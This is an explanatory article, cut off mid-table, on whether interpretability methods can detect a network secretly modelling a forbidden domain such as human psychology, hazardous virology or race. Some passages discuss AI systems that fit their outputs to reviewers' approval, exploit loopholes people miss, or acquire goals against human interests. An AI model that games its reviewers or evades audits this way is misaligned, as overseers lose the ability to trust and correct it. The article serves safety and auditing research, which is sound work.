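# Detecting Functionally Equivalent Representations of a Prohibited Domain Inside Neural Networks

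## Why a network might model a domain it was meant not to learn

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Programmers choose the examples and the measure of success but not what the trained network computes to reach an answer, so it is hard to keep it from modelling a particular subject. Yet some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that do not model human psychology, developers of biological models try to leave out hazardous virology, and discrimination law bars lenders from deciding by race. A prohibited domain is a subject that a rule forbids a network to model.

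A rule against modeling a particular domain is hard to enforce by inspection. A network can have no part that an inspector would label "race" or "what the reader believes" and still contain a functionally equivalent structure, meaning one that does the same job in producing the output as a model of the prohibited domain would, whatever its form. Finding these structures is a task for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Its main tests come from statistics, neuroscience and the theory of causation, and they measure different things.

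### Layers, activations and representations

A neural network consists of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and usually applies a simple function to the total before passing it on. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer produces a probability for each token that might come next.

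Activations are the numbers that a network's units take on while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A layer of 4,000 units produces 4,000 activations for a given token, which can be pictured as a single point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a thousand points, and the pattern of these points is the layer's representation of those inputs. A representation is therefore specific to one layer and one set of inputs, and an inspector who picks other inputs may see a different pattern.

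Individual units rarely correspond to single concepts. For example, a network may represent whether a sentence mentions a person as a direction in activation space, to which thousands of units each contribute a little. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights will usually use different directions for the same concept.

### The case for keeping a domain out

The most developed argument for banning a whole domain concerns people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) advised caution about advanced AI systems that contain human models, meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or think. Their main example is a system that designs mass transit for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data and the designs look good. This is fair evidence that the designs are good if the system contains no model of people. But a system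 that models human approval may have fitted its designs to the reviewers' judgement, which makes their review much less informative. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling raises the mutual information (a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another) between the outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them, so the audit is less independent. They compare the system to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They concede that some of the problem remains without human models, because developers who keep rejecting and rebuilding flawed systems also select for designs that fool them, but they expect that pressure to be weaker.

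Their other main argument is about bugs. Engineers may build a system that differs slightly from the one they intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant think the worst of these small mistakes involve information about people. A sign error in an objective about human preferences, for example, is worse than one in an objective about puzzles. An accurate psychological model also makes it easier for a system to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

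Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a similar proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a network only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internals, to ensure that "the model isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". Hubinger warned that a network that stays inside the sandbox could still build other models that do not, and that a very capable one might acquire goals at odds with human interests unless the inspection prevented it. The network would also be useless for research on aligning other AI systems with human aims, which requires thinking about people. Restricting the training data is the easy half of the proposal. The other half depends on the inspection, and Hubinger names no particular tool that could do it.

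Rohin Shah of DeepMind has argued against giving much priority to building networks without human models. Many safety methods have people watch and grade how a system reasons, as well as what it concludes. This feedback inevitably carries information about the people who give it, and the system will learn that information. Developers who insist on a network without human models therefore give up human oversight of its reasoning, and Shah expects such oversight to reduce risk considerably. Shah also doubts that a network would stay free of human models, because a powerful enough science system with goals of its own would have reason to study people and might do so quickly.

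Garrabrant's reasons shifted during this dispute towards what an inspector can distinguish. Inspectors may be able to distinguish a network that reasons about physics from one that reasons about people. Garrabrant sees far less hope of distinguishing a network that models people for honest purposes from one that models them in order to manipulate them. The disagreement depends largely on how good inspection can become. If inspectors could supervise reasoning about people in detail, the prohibition would do more harm than good. It looks attractive if they can only detect that such reasoning is happening, and pointless if they cannot detect it at all.

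Two other prohibitions are already in use. One covers hazardous knowledge, which developers withhold from training so that a model with public weights cannot help someone make a weapon. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the training data of Evo 2 omit the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and that those of ESM3-open omit a large set of viral proteins. The other prohibition covers protected attributes such as race and sex. Here the harm comes from using the attribute in a decision, so a lender might tolerate a network from which race could be recovered as long as race played no part in the loan, whereas a usable model of pathogen design is dangerous even when it is not being used.

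### How withheld facts come back

Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that a task could be free of people. Even the statement of a transit problem describes passengers, because transit exists to serve them. They used the term "implicit human models" for a subtler case, in which an abstract puzzle still carries information about whoever designed it. A network can learn to use such information because training strengthens whatever computation lowers the prediction error, and if people shaped the data, a variable that describes people can lower it. Deleting the documents that mention the variable does not stop training from favoring it.

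Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can recover a fact that no training document states. They invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction between these and known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the distances contained random noise. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris, and could name its country and typical food, with none of the distances in the prompt. In other tasks, models fine-tuned only on single coin flips identified a coin's bias, and models fine-tuned only on pairs of inputs and outputs wrote out the function that linked them. The researchers compared performance with a demanding baseline, which was how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different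 hidden item. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions at all, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to test both.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models were less able to combine separately learned facts into a new one, and traced the failures to difficulty in retrieving those facts. The two results are compatible because the hidden fact in the city task helped to predict every training example, so training pushed models towards learning it. Training may not reward a model for combining two facts before it is asked a question that needs both. Later work extended the positive result to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to pick risky options could describe themselves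 as risky.

These models are all old now, and the experiments hid little from them. GPT-3.5 already contained a lot of information about Paris but lacked the link to a new name. Whether a network can rebuild a domain that was missing from the start is a harder question. The evidence on it comes from filtering the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns.

### Withholding a whole domain

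In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about such biology when they had to rate each answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Yet they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the filter had kept out the facts but not the ability to reason with them.

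Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter, which acts on individual tokens instead of whole documents. They filtered medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The strictest version replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models performed around chance.

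Rathi and Radford then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations, to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. Probes did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered networks separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. Such a network represents the boundary of the domain but little of its content, and an auditor could easily mistake a representation of the boundary for one of the content.

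When a filtered network shows some grasp of the domain, the most obvious explanation is that the filter missed some of the relevant text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from a few phrases scattered through English documents. A cleaner test uses training data that cannot contain the domain. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931. Given several sample programs in its prompt, the model can write very simple new programs in Python, a modern programming language, but far less reliably than models trained on web text. This is weak evidence for a latent model of computing, since the samples probably supplied much of what the task required.

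Chess offers stronger evidence. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained networks to predict moves from games in which no check ever occurs. (A player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack at once.) They then gave the networks other games, up to the first check. In 65 to 68 percent of these games, the networks ranked the move that was played above all other legal replies, compared with 68 to 71 percent for networks with normal training. To test whether the networks merely favoured moves that are good in general, Marosi and Antal compared pairs of boards using the same two moves, one legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A ranking that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move on both. A network with 9.7 million parameters did so in 65 percent of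 pairs, one with 163 million in 78 percent, and networks with normal training in 93 to 97 percent.

A variant of the experiment shows that such learning can be hard to detect from a network's play. The games included checks, but training ignored the network's predictions whenever a player was in check. At those positions, the resulting network put 48 percent of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained network, which suggests it had not learned the rule. Yet the legal reply it rated most likely matched the move played 64 percent of the time, close to the fully trained network's 68 percent and far above the 30 percent expected by chance.

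Marosi and Antal also measured how much the remaining data contribute. Let *L* be a network's prediction error on everything outside the withheld skill, which serves as a gauge of general progress, and let *f* be the fraction of the skill's examples that training uses. For chess, the odds that the network assigns to a legal escape from check follow

odds(*L*, *f*) = *f* × odds(*L*, 1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(*L*, 0).

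The last term is the contribution of what the network learns from the other data. Early in training, a network that had learned from none of the check positions had about 13 percent of the odds of one trained on all of them, and this fell to about 1.4 percent late in training. Withholding data therefore hurts a network's performance more as the network improves. Much of the other data's contribution came from positions similar to the withheld ones. When Marosi and Antal also withheld positions in which a careless move would expose the king to attack, the contribution fell by 63 percent, compared with 19 or 33 percent for random removals. A filter that removes only the data inside a prohibited domain will leave such similar positions in the training set.

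Protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text, show a similar partial transfer. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded all viral proteins. Larger models predict the effects of mutations better. On viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size 36 percent as much as unfiltered models did, though the margin of error was wide (13 to 60 percent). Filtering mostly worsened predictions for one viral family, the retroviruses, and had almost no effect on some others.

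The speed at which a network regains a withheld skill is indirect evidence of what it already contained. Once Marosi and Antal restored the check positions, their most advanced chess networks reached a fixed level of competence with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a fresh network needs, or 3 to 7.5 percent counting the steps that restart training. As a control, they taught the same networks an arbitrary rule, made by scrambling the move labels. This rule was no harder for a fresh network, but these networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the true rule. General readiness to learn cannot explain that difference, so the networks must have held something specific to check. A similar effect appeared in a 7-billion-parameter language model that had seen only 3 percent of the usual documents on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent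 accuracy, against 76 percent for an unfiltered model, but closed half the gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

Among networks that scored near the floor on the withheld skill, test scores were barely better than chance at predicting which of two networks would relearn it more easily. They ranked 53 percent of pairs correctly, while a measure based on general progress ranked 85 percent correctly.

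For proteins, the absolute cost of recovery was also low. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost performance with at most about 80 dollars of computing time. The results on scale conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows for models predicting protein sequences. Recovery also depends on the training method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained against it throughout pretraining, by adjusting the weights at intervals to worsen the model's predictions of such text. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Their penalty applies to predictions, however, and a network can predict badly while its inner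 layers still hold much of the information needed to predict well, as the chess network did.

### Three forms of a forbidden model

Suppose a rule forbade a chess network from representing whether its king is in check. The network could violate the substance of the rule in at least three ways.

A network might compute the forbidden variable but represent it in different coordinates. Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *W* the weights the next layer applies to them. A second network can hold *Rh* instead, where *R* is a rotation or any other invertible matrix, and apply the weights *WR*⁻¹. Since *WR*⁻¹*Rh* = *Wh*, everything downstream is the same. The units of the second network need not resemble those of the first, so an inspector who knows which unit represents check in one chess network may find nothing at the same position in the other.

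A network can also do without the variable and hold others that together carry the same information. In chess, the king's square and the squares the opponent attacks determine whether the king is in check, and later layers can combine them whenever a move depends on it. In lending, postcode, first name and shopping habits may jointly indicate race nearly as well as a recorded entry would. When an intermediate computation combines them in this way and also influences the decision, the network engages in proxy use. Marosi and Antal removed the part of the activations through which attacked squares steer the king's moves, and the networks needed only 2.9 percent more training to learn the withheld rule. This suggests that a network may depend little on any one set of variables, though it is unclear from the figure alone whether the networks quickly rebuilt what was missing or managed by other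 means.

Finally, the network might run a different algorithm with the same effect. It could reject every move that would leave its king open to capture. Castling aside, this yields exactly the legal replies to a check, but the procedure never determines whether the king is in check now. Similarly, a network could please reviewers by comparing each draft with thousands of stored drafts that reviewers liked, without inferring anything about their beliefs. A rule against representing beliefs would not cover this method, but Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits still applies, because the drafts depend on what reviewers approve of, which makes their approval poor evidence that the drafts are good.

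## What it means for two internal structures to do the same job

An auditor who suspects that the chess network models check in some disguised form could be making any of three claims. The weakest, presence, is that the activations carry enough information to work out whether the king is in check. A stronger claim, use, is that this information affects the move the network picks. The strongest, job, is that the information affects the output as it would in a network that did model the domain, so that switching it from "not in check" to "in check" changes the network's moves in the way the rules of chess require. An auditor must establish this third claim to show that a structure is functionally equivalent.

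### Presence, use and job

Later layers can use only what reaches them. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality: a computation can lose information about its input but cannot add any. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies the inequality to language models. A model that relies on a property at some layer must hold it there in extractable form, but an auditor who can extract a property has not shown that the model relies on it. (Some networks have connections that bypass a layer, and these can carry information that the layer itself lacks.)

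Neural networks often contain information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes experiments in which models could not use a certain linguistic property to do their task, yet probes still recovered it reliably. This is unsurprising, because training rewards correct outputs and does not usually penalise a network for carrying unneeded information.

Some philosophers call an internal state a representation only if it does more than carry information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires that the system be able to exploit the information, and it proposes probes as a test of both conditions. But a successful probe shows only that some simple computation could extract the information, and the network's later layers may not perform any such computation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use more directly by removing the information and checking whether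 the network does its task differently. This test can also mislead, because a layer may encode the same property twice. If a probe finds the copy that later layers ignore, deleting that copy changes nothing, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the network does not use the property.

A language model can also use information about people without modelling their psychology. For example, it might track whether a noun refers to a person to choose between "who" and "which". A representation of what a reader believes would have wider and more specific effects. If the represented belief changed from "the bridge is safe" to "the bridge is unsafe", the language model should predict that the reader takes another route and warns others. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea by testing a network against a stated algorithm, while interpretive equivalence compares two networks without requiring a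 stated algorithm.

Which claim matters depends on the rule. For hazardous biology, the concern is whether the knowledge is present in the network at all. For race in lending, it is whether the network uses information about race. For human models, it is whether any internal structure does the job of one, since a system can fit its designs to its reviewers only if something inside it predicts their approval.

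### Proxy use

The most detailed definition of use comes from privacy research. In 2012 the retailer Target drew criticism for predicting from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system should "simulate ignorance" of protected information, either by never inferring it or by making decisions that its inferences do not affect. They call a violation proxy use.

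The auditor begins the test by splitting the program in two. One part, *p*₁, is an intermediate computation that takes the program's inputs and returns a value *U*. The other part, *p*₂, is the rest of the program, with *U* in place of *p*₁. Replacing *U* with *p*₁ in *p*₂ restores the original program.

The auditor then measures how closely *U* tracks the protected information *Z*. Let H(*U* | *Z*) be the uncertainty about *U*, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *Z*, and let H(*U*, *Z*) be the uncertainty about both together. Then

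association = 1 − [H(*U* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *U*)] / H(*U*, *Z*).

The score is 1 if *U* and *Z* determine each other and 0 if they are independent, and relabelling their values doesn't change it. It counts uncertainty in both directions because, if predicting *Z* from *U* were enough, almost any model with detailed inputs would count as using a proxy. For example, a full purchase history may reveal that a customer is pregnant, but pregnancy reveals little about the rest of the history, so the history as a whole gets a low score.

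To measure influence, the auditor draws two people at random, with inputs *x* and *x*′, and runs *p*₂ twice on the first person's inputs. One run uses the first person's own value of *U* and the other uses the second person's. Influence is the probability that the outputs differ:

influence = Pr[*p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*)) ≠ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*′))].

A program has proxy use if at least one way of cutting it gives an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. The auditor chooses both thresholds.

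A simplified example from Datta and colleagues' *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) shows why the auditor has to look inside the system. Suppose that half of a shop's customers are pregnant, that certain purchases indicate pregnancy perfectly, and that half of the pregnant customers and half of the others never look at advertisements. The shop sends baby-product advertisements to pregnant customers who look at advertisements and, as cover, to non-pregnant customers who don't. Half of each group receives them, so an outsider who compares recipients with pregnancies finds no association. The auditor instead isolates the test on purchases. Its result matches pregnancy exactly, so the association is 1. Flipping the result always reverses the shop's decision, and two random customers have different results half the time, so the influence is 1/2. The paper also gives an equivalent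 example involving a bank, postcodes and race.

Datta and colleagues also tested the definition on real data by training a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict income from about 48,000 census records without marital status. The tree used a "relationship" entry that was nearly equivalent to marital status. When they deleted that entry and retrained, the new tree contained another proxy for marital status, built from age, sex and capital losses, which they singled out using thresholds of 0.1 for both association and influence. In a model that predicted school grades, short study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but study time is plainly relevant to grades. Because some proxies are acceptable, Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge which ones are objectionable.

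### Why the definition depends on how a program is written

The auditor can cut a program only at the steps it contains, so two programs that compute the same function can get different verdicts. This looks like a defect, but Datta and colleagues proved that something like it is unavoidable. They listed four properties that a definition should have:

- A model has proxy use if it takes the protected attribute as an input and responds to it.
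- The verdict stays the same if the model instead computes that attribute from its other inputs.
- Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

No definition based only on the function from inputs to outputs can have all four. Suppose a model outputs 1 if *x* and *z* differ and 0 otherwise, where *z* is the protected attribute and *x* happens always to equal it. Changing *z* alone would change the output, so the model has proxy use. If the model instead computes *z* from *x*, it compares *x* with itself and always outputs 0, but by the rule about computed attributes it still has proxy use. However, a model that always outputs 0 ignores its inputs, so an auditor could replace them with inputs unrelated to *z* without changing the verdict on proxy use. With those inputs, the model cannot have proxy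 use.

How a program is worded can matter in practice. Suppose a shop sells four equally popular products, and each customer buys one. Pregnant customers buy only the first two products, and other customers buy only the last two. The shop advertises to anyone who bought the first or the third. Datta and colleagues treat a rule of this kind as innocent because its result is unrelated to pregnancy. But if the program tests for the two products separately, the test for the first product has an association of 0.21 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.31, both above the thresholds of 0.1.

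### Finding the place to cut

Datta and colleagues' detection algorithm cuts out each sub-expression of a program in turn, computes both scores, and reports each cut that reaches both thresholds. They proved that, given the possible cuts, it reports every instance their definition covers and nothing else. The algorithm needs the program and representative data that include the protected attribute, even if the program never receives that attribute. Datta and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the system is not trying to evade detection.

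The work required depends on how many cuts are possible. A decision tree has few, because each of its parts is a separate condition or branch. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, has exponentially many, because any group of terms could be the intermediate computation.

Finding proxies in a neural network is harder still. A layer of 4,000 units has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible groups of units, and even these don't cover every candidate if the network represents the attribute as a direction in activation space. Datta and colleagues note that one could write a deep network in their programming language, but the program would be prohibitively large. Their implementation can also miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination, and a network might well store an attribute this way.

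Treating a whole layer as one structure avoids the search for the relevant part but makes the association score nearly useless. If an auditor records a layer's activations on a thousand audit inputs, the result will usually be a thousand different patterns, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. An attribute that splits the inputs evenly in two carries 1 bit, so its association with the layer is about 0.1 if the layer reveals it at all. A layer that had isolated race would get the same score as one that only copied an application form from which race could be inferred. The auditor therefore needs a way to find the relevant part of a layer before these measures become informative.

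### Outputs are too weak a standard and weights too strong

An auditor who compares a network with a reference network known to have or to lack a model of the domain must still decide what has to match.

Identical outputs are too weak a standard for deciding that two internal structures do the same job. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that two networks can give similar outputs while using dissimilar representations. For example, a network that works out whether a customer is pregnant and a network that has memorised the right decision for every customer give the same outputs, but only the first infers anything about pregnancy. It is safer to infer different representations from different outputs, because the representations must then differ at some layer unless the final layer alone explains the difference.

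Requiring identical weights is too strict a test of whether two structures do the same job. An engineer can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive totals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The engineer can double all the weights coming into one of these units, as well as its constant term, and halve the weights going out, again without changing any output. A comparison of raw weights would treat the altered network as a different one.

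*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that undoing the reordering and rescaling before comparing is not always enough. In some networks with two hidden layers (layers between input and output), one can shift the threshold at which a unit becomes active and compensate exactly in the next layer. Examining only neighbouring layers can miss some of these changes. The paper constructs a network in which each pair of successive layers fixes its weights up to reordering and rescaling, but three layers together do not.

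These extra symmetries are rare among random weights. With ten units in each of two hidden layers and at least ten inputs, their bounds imply that about 99 percent of weight settings have no equivalents of the same shape except those produced by reordering and rescaling units. But an audited network may have a different shape from the reference network, and then there is no unit-by-unit match to look for.

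A useful standard lies somewhere between the two. It should ignore changes that don't affect the job, such as reordering the units, and register those that do. Klabunde and colleagues describe how some researchers treat representations as equivalent if they match after reordering, others after rotation, and others after any invertible linear map. Each choice determines which changes the comparison can't detect.

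### How hard it is to check exact equivalence

Even the weak standard is hard to verify. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) defines strict equivalence as two networks giving the same output on every possible input. Testing a sample of inputs can disprove equivalence by finding a single disagreement, but it can't prove equivalence, however many outputs match.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe an efficient way to check whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. The method subtracts one network from the other and tests whether the difference is zero everywhere. Each hidden unit puts a crease in the function along a flat boundary, so the method groups units that share a boundary and checks whether their creases cancel. If they all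 do, the difference is affine, and evaluating it at a few points shows whether it is zero everywhere.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. If someone finds an input on which the networks differ, others can check it quickly, but every known general method of proving that no such input exists takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and a positive value near any assignment that does. Checking whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero therefore decides whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem.

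Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for networks with two hidden layers if the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and the weights contain no special coincidences. The networks in the hardness proof don't meet the width condition, since their first hidden layer has more than four times as many units as there are inputs.

Tolerating small differences does not make the problem easier in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a proof that checking agreement to within a fixed margin is also coNP-complete, though *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) identifies a flaw in part of that proof. An auditor might require only that two classifiers always pick the same top answer, but the 2024 paper proves that finding a violation of this is NP-complete, so confirming that there are none is coNP-complete.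 Approximate agreement also need not carry over from one comparison to the next, which is a drawback for audits. If network A is within 0.1 of B everywhere and B is within 0.1 of C, A and C may still differ by 0.2.

Equivalence is harder to check for transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer's attention layers let each position in a text use information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version in which each position uses information from exactly one other. It proves that deciding whether two such networks accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions any algorithm needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is because a small transformer can implement an enormous counter, and the shortest text it accepts may be doubly exponentially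 long.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a transformer with the usual softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions, accepts any text at all. This holds even with only two attention layers. No algorithm can always decide whether two such networks are equivalent either, because comparing a network with one that rejects everything would show whether it accepts any text. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) contains a similar proof for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

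These are worst-case results, and the proofs of undecidability allow texts of any length. A deployed model has a maximum input length and finite precision, so an auditor could in principle list every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ texts of 100 tokens. Particular pairs of networks may be much easier to compare. Practical tools exist for ordinary layered networks, but Bergsträßer and colleagues say these tools largely cannot handle transformers.

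The difficulty extends to internal structures because the part of a network that leads up to one unit is itself a network. Deciding whether that unit equals a forbidden variable on every input is therefore also an equivalence problem. In practice, an auditor has to test a sample of inputs, and the finding may not hold for inputs unlike those in the sample.

### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates what each test measures. Each input has a permitted attribute *a* and a forbidden attribute *f*. Both are either +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The hidden layer has two units, which hold *c* · *a* and *f*, where *c* is a positive scaling factor. The output copies the unit that holds *f*. The reference network has one hidden unit, which holds *f*, and its output copies that unit. No unit applies ReLU, so negative values pass through.

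| *a* | *f* | Hidden layer of the toy network | Hidden unit of the reference network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (*c*, +1) | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (*c*, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−*c*, +1) | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−*c*, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The forbidden attribute is present in the toy network, the output depends on it, and it does the same job as in the reference network. This is true for every value of *c*, so a test for functionally equivalent structure should give the same positive result whether *c* is 0.1 or 100.

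The measures of Datta and colleagues give that result if the auditor divides the network in the right place. The unit that holds *f* has an association of 1 with the forbidden attribute. Its influence is 1/2, because two random inputs differ in *f* half the time and the output changes whenever *f* does. The unit that holds *c* · *a* scores 0 on both measures. For the whole hidden layer, the influence is still 1/2 but the association falls to 1/2, because the layer carries two bits and only one of them concerns *f*.

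If the rule forbade *a* instead, the same network would be a case of presence without use. The unit that holds *c* · *a* would have an association of 1 with the forbidden attribute and an influence of 0. With a large *c*, this unused attribute would account for most of the variance in the layer's activations. At *c* = 10, its share is 100/101, which leaves about 1 percent for the attribute that determines every output.

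## Testing whether forbidden information can be decoded

The most common test for presence is a probe. An auditor chooses inputs with known labels, such as chess positions marked "check" or "not check", and records one layer's activations on each. The auditor then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network, and scores the classifier on inputs it was not trained on.

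A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe usually has its own hidden layer, so it can detect combinations of activations that no weighted sum can. Auditors report either accuracy or AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

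A weak probe misses information that the layer holds in a form the probe can't read. A strong probe has the opposite problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer loses nothing from the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A strong probe for check might find only the positions of the pieces and work out the attacks on the king itself, and the auditor would then credit the network with the probe's own computation. (Causal tests have a similar weakness if they allow arbitrary nonlinear alignment maps, which re-express activations as the variables of an algorithm.)

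### Baselines for a probe's score

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

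"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a gap, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

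Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The usual interpretation of control tasks assumes that only the probe can learn random labels, but a pretrained model may help it learn them.

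Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights still pass on some information about the input, so if a probe does equally well on the untrained network, its score on the trained one isn't evidence that training produced a representation of the variable. An auditor can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one because its probes might have relied on an activation's position in a text. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and measured how much better the probes did with the real labels.

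Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg compared published probes of Llama-2-Chat, a language model, with a classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences of the conversations. The probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy is not enough to establish whether Llama-2-Chat models its users.

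Probes for whether a statement is true did much better on this test. Some trained on number comparisons reached 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, while a text-only classifier trained the same way scored 0.49. Testing a probe on a different kind of input from its training data removes many of the surface cues it could have used.

### How the wrong labels hid a model of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, not the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 percent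 of the time before training and 0.01 percent after. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4 percent, not far below the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7 percent on the trained network but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

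Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe had an error rate of only 0.4 percent.

| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
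|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
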